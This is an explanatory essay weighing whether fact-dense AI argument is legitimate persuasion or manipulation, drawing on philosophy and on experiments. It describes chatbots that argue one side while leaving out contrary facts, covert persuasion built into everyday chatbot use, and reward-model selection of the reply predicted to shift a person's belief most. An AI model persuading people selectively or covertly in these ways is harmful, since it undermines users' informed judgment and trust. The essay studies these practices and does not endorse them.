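# Whether fact-dense argument by AI is legitimate influence or manipulation

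## The question and the argument that true facts cannot manipulate

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, mostly chatbots, to change what people believe or do. It tends to work best when the chatbot fills the conversation with facts. *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes experiments in which the most persuasive systems made arguments dense with checkable information. Philosophers usually treat giving someone true reasons as the respectful way to change their mind. They contrast it with manipulation, a form of influence that most people think is wrong and that is neither force nor simply offering reasons. This distinction is harder to apply to a machine that can produce dozens of claims in minutes for whichever side its operator picks.

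Suppose a person doubts that their city should cap yearly rent increases, and a campaign group tells a chatbot to win them over. In 14 minutes the chatbot sends six replies of about 294 words each, with 37 factual claims in total. These include the share of income local tenants spend on rent, how many households moved out after an increase, and what happened to evictions in a town with a similar cap. All 37 claims are true and favour the cap. The chatbot leaves out figures on landlords who stopped building, which it could have supplied just as easily. By the end the person supports the cap. Did the campaign group give this person good reasons, or manipulate them?

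The numbers in this example (the rent conversation) are realistic. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human experts try to change people's minds about British policy questions. AI replies averaged 294 words, and AI conversations averaged about 37 claims. The six replies and the 14 minutes are medians over conversations with AI and human persuaders together. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, including the time the person spends typing.

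The truth of all 37 claims is an assumption, and the experiment does not support it. Accuracy varied widely, with some models more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. The assumption is useful because it isolates the philosophical question. If a third of the claims were false, few people would dispute that deception was what was wrong with the conversation.

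### Language models and persuasion experiments

The chatbot in the example is a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next, and that writes its replies by repeatedly making such predictions. A prompt is the written instruction or question that someone gives the model. The campaign group's prompt might be one line telling the model to argue for the cap and use plenty of facts. The recipient (the person the AI or human persuader is trying to convince) would not normally see the prompt. Post-training is the further training that a company gives a model after building it, to shape how the model behaves. Companies use it to make models helpful and polite, and researchers have used it to make them more persuasive.

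A landlords' association could get 37 claims against the cap from the same model by changing a few words of the prompt. Most policy disputes presumably have enough true facts on each side to fill fifteen minutes.

Persuasion experiments mostly measure attitudes. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) explains that psychologists use "attitude" to mean a general evaluation of a thing, a person or a policy, based on some mixture of beliefs, feelings and past behaviour, whereas philosophers writing about persuasion mostly have beliefs in mind. So a recipient's attitude to the rent cap can improve because they now believe something new about evictions, or because they feel warmer towards tenants, and researchers can't tell which from a single rating.

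In Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments, recipients first rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a persuader or to a control group, whose members chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards everyone rated the same stance again. Suppose that people who had the rent conversation end at an average of 58, and that comparable people in the control group end at 46. The effect is then 12 percentage points (pp), meaning 12 points on the 0–100 scale. The control group matters because some people change their rating for reasons unrelated to any argument, and because chatting with a machine might itself put people in a more agreeable mood.

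A figure like this measures how far people's views shifted on average. It would be the same whether they weighed every claim or agreed out of fatigue.

### Four things to keep apart

People who say that AI persuades "with facts" may mean any of four things, and the rent conversation settles only two of them.

A fact-checkable claim is one specific enough for someone to check whether it is true, such as "rents here rose 9% last year" but not "tenants deserve better." Information density is the number of these claims a persuader makes in one conversation, whether or not they are true. A chatbot can therefore raise its information density by making things up.

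Accuracy is the share of those claims that are true. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that the prompts and training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. It warned against reading this as evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones. One possible explanation is that a model told to supply more and more facts runs out of reliable ones and uses less reliable claims. If so, the assumption of perfect accuracy overstates the chatbot's actual accuracy, and does so more as the number of claims rises.

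Then there is argument quality, which is how strongly an argument supports its conclusion. The number of tenants in the city is checkable and may be perfectly accurate, yet it has almost no bearing on whether a cap would help them. Counting claims can also exaggerate how much support there is. Twelve monthly eviction figures are twelve claims, but they amount to something closer to one reason. (Older psychology experiments measured argument quality by the favourable thoughts that an argument prompted in readers, which is a fact about readers and need not match the logical strength of the argument.)

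The last concept is processing depth, which psychologists also call elaboration. It is how much the recipient thinks about the content of an argument. One recipient may stop at the eviction figure and wonder whether the town resembles their own. Another may skim six long replies and conclude that a position with so much support is probably right. The second recipient is using a heuristic cue, a feature such as length or number of arguments that people use as a shortcut instead of judging the content.

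The rent conversation contains 37 claims, all accurate. The case for calling it legitimate depends heavily on how well those claims support the cap and how hard the recipient thinks about them, neither of which is specified.

### The standard argument

Someone who sees nothing wrong with the rent conversation can defend it like this:

1. Influence through reasons that a person can inspect and reject respects that person's rational agency, which is the capacity to form beliefs and make choices by weighing reasons.
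2. Accurate, relevant facts are reasons of this kind.
3. Fact-dense AI argument works by supplying such facts.

Therefore, fact-dense AI argument is legitimate influence, so long as its facts are accurate and relevant.

Premise 1, which links inspectable reasons to respect, has many supporters. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, note that rational persuasion is usually treated as the innocent alternative to manipulation and coercion, and cite the philosophers Gerald Dworkin, Marcia Baron and Patricia Greenspan as examples. Rational persuasion here means changing someone's attitude only by giving reasons that the person recognises and acts on. The idea is that people who are given only reasons can still make up their own minds, so the persuader has not wronged them. Mitchell and Douglas add that people who rely on this idea seldom define rational persuasion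 or mention cases in which it is not innocent.

Some writers go further and think respect calls for persuasion. In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall quotes the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who count trying to persuade one's fellow citizens among the most basic activities of a healthy democracy. Marshall thinks this view is too optimistic. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) likewise describes the equation of rational persuasion with respectful treatment as "widely accepted" but rejects it. Premise 1 is therefore the common view, though some writers dispute it.

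Baron treats being manipulative as a vice in *Manipulativeness*, though she also takes seriously the idea that a person can go too far in the opposite direction. In a 2003 article, Greenspan explains more fully what the victim has to complain about. Police who play "good cop/bad cop" with a suspect who would have listened to plain argument fail to respect him as someone who can respond to reasons. That fits premise 1 well, but Greenspan does not think that manipulation requires a falsehood. Another of her examples is a visibly agitated administrator who habitually seeks a colleague's agreement on serious matters right before a class. The colleague may know everything needed to decide well, and may even see through the tactic, but still have a complaint because the agitation intrudes on the deliberation. A rapid stream of true claims is not quite the same, but it is similar enough that Greenspan's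 account offers uncertain support for the view that true facts cannot manipulate.

The same contrast appears in current writing about AI. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), a September article by an Oxford academic who studies AI's effects on society, describes persuasion as giving people "reasons they can inspect (and of course reject)". Manipulation, for Simon, skips that process by deceiving people. Simon draws the distinction in passing, in an article mostly about why persuasive AI may struggle to get and hold anyone's attention, so it is not a worked-out theory. On this common view, the rent conversation is persuasion, because the chatbot states nothing false and the recipient can challenge any claim or stop typing. It would be manipulation only if leaving out the case against the cap counts as deceiving someone, which Simon's distinction alone does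 not settle.

Researchers who test AI models use a slightly stricter version. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's rational scrutiny. Simon asks that people be able to inspect the reasons, while the stricter version seems to require that they actually inspect some of them. The difference hardly matters with three claims. With 37 claims in 14 minutes, a recipient could check any one of them but not all. This raises the problem of information overload, in which more information arrives than a person can weigh in the time available. Given the experiments, Premise 1 must therefore be tested against the competing accounts of manipulation and against the possibility that overload takes away a person's ability to inspect and reject reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes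 that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends.

Premise 2, that accurate and relevant facts are reasons of the right kind, looks close to true by definition. Mitchell and Douglas understand a reason as a fact that actually counts in favour of an attitude, which rules out false claims and true but irrelevant ones. Any single claim about evictions in the rent conversation could meet that definition. But even if each of the 37 claims counts in favour of the cap, together they can give a wrong idea of where the balance of evidence lies. McKenna describes a historian who builds up a favourite figure by choosing only flattering facts. McKenna allows that such a historian may even be engaging in rational persuasion, but says the historian is "clearly being manipulative". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) makes the more cautious claim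 that accurate information in advertising seems less likely to manipulate than other techniques, though the selection of it might. The main test of premise 2 is selective evidence, meaning true evidence that a persuader chooses because it supports one side while leaving out known contrary evidence.

Even if all three premises hold, they don't quite establish the conclusion. Respecting someone's rational agency might avoid manipulating them without making the influence legitimate. A persuader can give excellent reasons and still do harm, or meddle in something that is none of their business. Mitchell and Douglas define rational persuasion carefully in order to argue that it can be wrong. The other wrongs and benefits of persuading with true reasons bear on whether the influence is legitimate, as do the lines that lawmakers, AI developers and evaluators have drawn in practice.

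That leaves premise 3, the claim that fact-dense AI argument works by supplying relevant, accurate facts. It is the empirical premise, and Mitchell and Douglas's definition helps to show what it would take for it to be true. On their account, one party rationally persuades another to adopt an attitude if four conditions hold:

- the persuader brings it about that the other person adopts the attitude;
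- the persuader does so only by giving reasons for it;
- the other person adopts it on the basis of recognising at least some of those reasons;
- the persuader intends all of this.

The campaign group can satisfy the condition about intention, whether or not chatbots have intentions. The condition about recognising reasons is harder to satisfy. Mitchell and Douglas illustrate it with a caller who urges someone to replace an old, insecure phone. The listener does not care about security, but notices during the call how bad the sound is and decides to buy a new phone because of that. The caller got the intended result, but not through the reasons given. A recipient who comes round to the rent cap because the replies were long and full of numbers is in much the same position as the listener. However, the definition requires only some of the reasons to be recognised, so someone who took in five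 of the 37 claims and changed their mind because of them would qualify.

The headline results do not make clear which of these describes real recipients. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more claims persuade more, and they list several explanations that their data cannot separate. Each extra claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that this recipient cares about, or the number of claims may itself serve as a heuristic cue. The first two explanations are compatible with premise 3, at least when the claims are true and relevant, but the third would undermine it. Experiments on the number of facts, their relevance and accuracy, and how deeply people process them can narrow this down, and there is the most evidence on the number of facts.

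## How the number of facts affects AI persuasion

### Counting claims

Testing whether more facts persuade more people requires counting the facts. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the fact-checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. They found 466,769, or about five per conversation. On a sample that both the model and the fact-checkers counted, their counts had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean the counts rose and fell together perfectly and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

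The correlation between the model's claim counts and human counts is good enough for comparing one kind of conversation with another. It is weaker evidence that any particular count is accurate, because counts that were always twice the human ones would still correlate perfectly with them. The counts also don't measure argument quality.

### Eight ways to argue

The conversations came from three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The experiments used 19 language models and covered 707 political issues, with stances from both left and right. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid.

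The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies for each conversation. One was to focus on facts and evidence. Others included storytelling, moral reframing (arguing for a policy from values the recipient already holds) and deep canvassing, a door-to-door campaigning technique that relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience. The baseline was a prompt whose only instruction was "Be as persuasive as you can".

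The information prompt was the most persuasive, moving recipients by 10.60 pp against 8.34 pp for the basic prompt, a gain of 27%. The next-best strategy beat the basic prompt by only 1.37 pp, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. This fits poorly with the theory that people reject political facts that don't suit their side and respond better to appeals to identity and values. But the result only shows how well each strategy works when these models carry it out, and a chatbot may be bad at deep canvassing.

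Models received prompts at random, so the prompt caused the difference. It is less certain that the number of claims caused it. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims under each strategy with the average persuasive effect and found a correlation of 0.77. The uncertainty interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, as expected with so few strategies. The slope was 0.30 percentage points per claim, so a strategy that produced ten more claims than another tended to persuade by about 3 points more. This does not mean that adding one more statistic to the rent conversation would move the recipient by 0.30 points.

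Some models responded to the information prompt much more strongly than others. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than ten without it. It was also among the most persuasive models in the experiments.

Across all the randomised conditions, meaning every combination of model, prompt and training in the study, differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect. Among models post-trained by commercial developers, the share was 75%. These percentages describe why some conditions persuaded more than others, so they do not show how much facts contributed to any particular person's change of mind.

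Personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers tried giving the model the recipient's initial rating and a written explanation of it, and training models on data that included age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 pp to a baseline of 8.5 pp, and no version added more than 1 pp. In these experiments, a chatbot without personal data was almost as persuasive as one with it, although many people think of AI manipulation as a machine studying its target to find a weak spot. Misuse of personal information is therefore a weak basis for objecting to the rent conversation.

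Model size mattered more than personalisation. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a 1.59 percentage point increase in persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.50 percentage points apart in persuasion.

### How a reward model picks replies

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. The method that worked used a reward model, which is a second AI model that scores possible replies. They built it from 56,283 further conversations in which they knew how far each recipient's opinion had moved, and trained it to predict that movement from the text. At each turn of a new conversation, the system then worked like this:

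1. The recipient sends a message.
2. The persuading model writes at least 12 different replies.
3. The reward model takes the conversation so far, adds each candidate reply in turn, and predicts how much the recipient's belief will change.
4. The recipient receives the reply with the highest prediction and never sees the others.

With a system like this, the six replies in the rent conversation would be the survivors of at least 72 drafts.

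On open models, which anyone can download and modify, the reward model added 2.32 percentage points to a baseline of 7.3. With it, a small Llama model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger system. So the campaign group might not need access to a leading company's model. Training the open models only to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

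The reward model scores replies only on predicted belief change, so the selection step has no rule favouring facts. The chosen replies still contained 1.15 more claims per conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues take this as further evidence that information drives persuasion. The increase is in the direction their account predicts, but it is too small to explain most of the effect. At 0.30 pp per claim, 1.15 extra claims should add about 0.35 pp, roughly a seventh of the gain they observed. The rest must have come from something else that the reward model picked up, perhaps better-chosen claims or a more effective tone. The claim counts don't show which it was, and this matters a good deal to anyone defending the premise that fact-dense AI argument works by supplying facts.

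The reward model helped much less with models that developers had already trained heavily, with an average gain of 0.63 percentage points. The researchers suspect that these models write very similar replies each time, so the reward model has few distinct replies to choose from.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

If the number of claims matters, AI should have an advantage over people, who can't type dozens of statistics in a few minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their 2026 comparison of AI with human experts, which is the source of the numbers in the rent conversation. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 recipients, and later added a follow-up survey to the paper. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued about ten UK policy questions, and every AI model had the information prompt that had done best in the earlier work. The researchers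 did not tell recipients whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Number of people | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople who won through a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the human debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy questions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. Yet in the first two experiments, no individual human's estimated effect was higher than the AI average.

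The obvious difference between the debaters and the AI was how fast they produced text. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced its 294-word replies in less than one second.

### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI in two ways. They first coached 43 of the debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and see what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which may be due to chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

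The other approach was to hold the AI to a debater's pace, at about 51 words and 92 seconds per message. The delay was simple to arrange, since the software could hold each reply back. Length was harder because the models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers corrected the target every day. If *E* is the average length they wanted, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the conversations already collected, then the next day's target was

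(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

Suppose the target average was 51 words and the model had averaged 60 by the halfway point. The new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words, which would bring the final average back to 51 if the model met it. In practice, the constrained AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds.

The constrained AI no longer had a lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained version. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, but the number of turns hardly changed, so the drop in persuasion was not due to conversations ending early.

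Recipients also rated their conversation partners. When the researchers constrained the AI, ratings for argument strength and for how much recipients had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by between 6 and 7 points, and recipients found the slower AI more human. Hackenburg and colleagues read this as a sign that the constraint mainly removed information. That seems right, but the ratings only measure recipients' impressions. Recipients who were merely impressed by long replies full of numbers would presumably also have rated the arguments as strong and said they had learned a lot.

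Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The R² was about as high among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders.

The fit uses a logarithmic scale, so every doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount of persuasion, and going from 3 claims to 6 adds as much as going from 18 to 36. This implies diminishing returns, which the constrained condition also suggests. Removing 25 claims reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 pp, or about 0.17 pp per claim, a little over half the 0.30 pp in the 2025 experiments. This comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and counting procedures. In the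 rent conversation, the last dozen claims therefore probably added much less persuasion than the first dozen.

Another result from the constrained condition fits the claim-count account less neatly. Coaching increased the number of claims debaters made by 54%, or about 1.6 claims, which implies that coached debaters made between four and five per conversation. The constrained AI made about 12 and persuaded people no better. If the number of claims were all that mattered, it should have been more persuasive. This is consistent with the paper's own analysis, in which humans came out 1.4 pp ahead of AI for a given number of claims when the constrained AI was included, although this too could be chance. Debaters may have made each claim more persuasive by choosing it better or by tying it more closely to what the recipient had just written.

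### Separating facts from length and speed

Hackenburg's two projects randomised the prompt, the use of a reward model, the kind of persuader and the constraint on the AI, among other things, but not the number of claims on its own. In both, the number of claims changed when the researchers changed something else, so its link to persuasion is a correlation.

This is a particular problem for the constrained condition. Multiplying average message length by average number of turns gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation for the unconstrained AI and 350 for the constrained one. The constraint removed about four-fifths of the words and two-thirds of the claims, and it made recipients wait a minute and a half for each reply, which could have bored them or made them lose track of the conversation. The loss of 4.2 pp is the combined effect of all these changes. The constrained AI made about one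 claim every 29 words, compared with one every 52 for the unconstrained AI, so the unconstrained AI's advantage didn't come from a higher concentration of facts.

Two findings suggest that length alone does not explain why fact-dense replies persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues included both word count and number of claims in one statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a set of experiments on conspiracy beliefs, roughly halving the length of the AI's replies made no detectable difference to their effect, but removing facts and reasoned counterargument weakened it considerably.

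Removing the facts is a more direct test than slowing the AI down, and one study did this during real election campaigns. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for presidential candidates in the United States and Poland and for party leaders in Canada before each country voted. In Canada and Poland, they told some chatbots, chosen at random, to avoid facts and evidence. According to Petrova's (2025) news report on the work, *AI can change political opinions*, this reduced the chatbots' persuasive power by more than half.

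The results for voting intentions are less consistent. In Canada, chatbots arguing for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of recipients who said they would vote for him by 7.20 percentage points when they could use facts and by 2.46 when they could not, comparing answers before and after the conversation. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between chatbots with and without facts for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, or for either of the two main candidates in the first round of the Polish election. A yes-or-no question about voting can miss real changes in how people feel about a candidate. The lack of significant differences is therefore weak evidence that facts made no difference, but it does show that the Poilievre result is not a general rule about votes.

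A chatbot barred from using facts has to persuade some other way, and it may do that badly, so the no-facts experiments show only that these models persuade better with evidence than with the alternatives they use. Because the experiments compare having facts with having none, they also don't show whether 37 facts persuade better than 12. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, point out that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success out of 27 strategies that the chatbots used. This is also a correlation, because the chatbots themselves chose which strategies to use and when.

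Randomized experiments suggest that telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive, and that forbidding facts often makes it less so. The number of claims probably causes this effect, but that has not been proven. Even if it does, the number may be acting only as a heuristic cue.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Dense information seems to help AI change people's attitudes but not their actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to support one of eight causes, such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. The main test was whether people would sign a real petition, which required entering their name and email address on a separate website.

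In the second of two experiments, people who talked to a persuasive AI were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people in the control group. Of the eight strategies, the information prompt changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. In the first experiment, the information prompt increased support for the petition much more than other prompts did, but had about the same effect on signing.

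Attitudes also moved more in conditions where people said they had learned more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment. Signing had no detectable relationship with learning, and the conditions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures.

The researchers explain this result by distinguishing persuasion from mobilisation. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Someone who already favours a rent cap doesn't need 37 reasons for it, but may need to be asked to sign today. The difference between strategies was also modest. Even the fact-heavy prompt raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, so dense information still worked but lost its special advantage over the other strategies.

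A different kind of fact, about what an action would achieve, may do more to get people to act. In the fourth experiment of the comparison with human experts, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what a single donation to Save the Children achieves. Participants could then give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to the AI gave an extra 21.3% of the bonus, and people who had talked to professional canvassers gave an extra 6.6%. The researchers didn't test the AI with a different prompt, so nobody can say how much of its effect was due to the facts.

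### Persuasion outside paid experiments

Nearly all of these results come from paid participants who had set aside time for the conversation and had little else on the page competing for their attention. In the election experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which is one reason Nature Asia (2025), in its summary of the research, calls the effect in real political settings unclear. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a 14-minute text conversation about policy is hard to reproduce when participants aren't paid.

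In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to measure persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot, also for eight weeks, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

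Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. These shifts correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

This is partly because the chatbot rarely mentioned basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. But people who did receive the message barely changed their views either. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much weaker than the long, information-dense conversations of other experiments. The passages that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open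 version. So the experiment gives good evidence that covert hints have little effect, but it hardly tests dense argument. If anything, it supports the idea that volume matters, though the open conversation differed from the hints in many other ways.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, November 2026) accepts that AI is more persuasive than expert humans in studies, but argues that there is no sign of this in the real world. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations gained a real audience. Tadepalli calls the studies "easy-mode persuasion" because participants have already agreed to listen.

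Election results have too many causes for a polling error to be strong evidence about AI. Failed advertisements are also weak evidence about chatbots that argue back, because in the 2025 experiments a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Better evidence comes from a campaign that used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Only 1.7% of the people it targeted replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 10,000 voters, that would be 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations.

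Others are less sure than Tadepalli. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, agrees that the advantage probably doesn't carry over outside the lab, but thinks it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are. Velez and colleagues note that even a very small effect could matter in a close election, and opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots for more things in their daily lives. In the last week of September 2026, with the midterms approaching, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

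Most of this dispute is about how many people will have a conversation like the one about rent. That number affects how much harm or good fact-dense AI argument could do across an electorate. For someone who reads all six replies, the best available estimate of the average shift still comes from the paid experiments, and is around 13 percentage points.

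## Whether relevant, accurate facts do the persuading

If claims that only look like evidence persuade people as well as good evidence does, the rent conversation might have worked just as well with 37 invented or irrelevant figures. Some researchers have studied this by removing the evidence from a chatbot's arguments, and others by comparing chatbots that stick to the truth with chatbots that don't.

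### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand examined the components of a kind of AI conversation that had reduced belief in conspiracy theories in their earlier research. They ran two experiments with 2,193 US adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and explained why they found it credible. A language model summarised the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds of conversation with a chatbot that had received their reasons, and rated the sentence again.

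In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers compared a baseline chatbot with versions that each differed from it in one way. This experiment had no control group, so the figures below are changes from before the conversation to after it.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the chatbot argued against the theory with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
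| Inform only | The chatbot's task was to describe the evidence, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The chatbot kept its replies as short as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Openly persuasive | Participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate in which each side would try to win over the other | 11.9 |
| No facts | The chatbot could not use evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 3.8 |

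Only the no-facts version differed detectably from the baseline. Of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it after the baseline conversation and 5.7% after the no-facts one. Two more versions, which changed only how the researchers measured belief, made no detectable difference either.

Without facts, the chatbot still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It often asked people to think of those the events had hurt, such as the victims of 9/11. It told one participant that UFO stories were like the tales of hidden treasure that children hear, and that person's belief dropped from 85 to 10. Such cases were unusual. In the second experiment, people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, also lowered their ratings by 1.4 points, so stories and sympathy probably account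 for even less than 3.8 points. The no-facts replies also contained a little reasoning. One asked the participant to imagine a global group keeping a huge secret for centuries, which is a fairly good argument.

The no-facts instruction removed specific facts, sources, precision and reasoned rebuttal together. The result is strong evidence that people respond to the combination, but it can't show which part matters most.

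The inform-only version helps someone defending the rent conversation, because it suggests that the facts persuade even without any intention to persuade. But the comparison is limited, since an honest summary of the evidence is bound to count against the claim that the moon landing was faked. A summary about rent caps would have to include the landlords who stopped building, and might not change anyone's views very much.

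The second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether persuasion requires a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation and by 11.8 after a single message written for that participant. Allowing for the control group, the single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. Rapport built over several turns therefore can't account for most of the effect, although back-and-forth may add something.

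People do not simply defer to a machine. Participants who trusted AI more changed their minds more, by about 2.1 points for each step on a seven-point trust scale, but those one standard deviation below the average in trust still moved 10.7 points further than the control group.

If evidence is doing the persuading, it should work best on people who are willing to revise their beliefs in response to it. The researchers checked this with data from one of their 2024 experiments, in which 623 people, about 12 days after talking to the AI, filled in a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking. One item, for example, is about whether what you believe matters more than the evidence against it. The AI's effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation of open-mindedness. This is weak support, because some people may have called themselves open-minded after the conversation changed their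 minds, and a Bayesian analysis found the data almost equally compatible with no relationship. The effect was also still 12.2 points among people one standard deviation below the average, so people did not need to be especially open-minded to be persuaded.

### Which claims went with larger changes

The researchers also used language models to extract and sort the chatbots' claims. About half of the claims in the first experiment were specific and empirical, such as the claim that the flag on the Moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge. Far fewer were inferences about what would follow if the theory were true, such as that thousands of people would have had to keep a secret for over 50 years.

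The number of specific empirical claims had no relationship with how far people's views moved, with an estimated effect of −0.003 points per additional claim. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of inferences in a conversation was associated with about 1.5 points more movement, and the same increase in the share of moral or political judgments with about 2.0 points less.

A second analysis scored the chatbot's first message on how strongly it rebutted the participant's own claims with contrary evidence, alternative explanations and flaws in the logic. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief. Building rapport had no detectable relationship with belief change. Within the baseline version, first messages with more claims tended to score lower on rebuttal (a correlation of −0.30), so a message can contain many facts and barely address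 why someone believes the theory.

This is some of the best evidence against the idea that facts persuade only as a heuristic cue. If people were just registering how many facts there were, more facts should have moved them further. But the evidence is correlational, and the researchers ran these analyses after seeing the results. The chatbot may also have produced more facts for more complicated theories or more stubborn people, which would hide any benefit of the extra facts.

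In the baseline version, belief also fell slightly more among people whose theory an AI fact-checker rated false or mostly false, by 13.4 points compared with 11.0 for the whole sample. In the no-facts version, their belief fell slightly less, by 2.9 points compared with 3.8. This is what we would expect if people respond to the strength of the evidence, since there is more good evidence against a false theory than against a partly true one.

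### Why the concise chatbot lost nothing

The concise chatbot wrote 52% fewer words than the baseline and made 32% fewer claims (about 18 per conversation instead of 26), but it persuaded people at least as well. Yet when Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to a human debater's pace and message length, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points. On the face of it, this drop shows that volume matters a lot, which contradicts the result from the concise chatbot.

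The different sizes of the two cuts explain much of this conflict. The constrained AI made about 25 fewer claims, and its persuasive effect fell by roughly 0.17 percentage points per claim lost. At that rate, leaving out 8.5 claims, as the concise chatbot did, would reduce the effect by about 1.4 points. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 6–7 points, more than half of the baseline effect, so it would almost certainly have missed a loss of 1.4 points.

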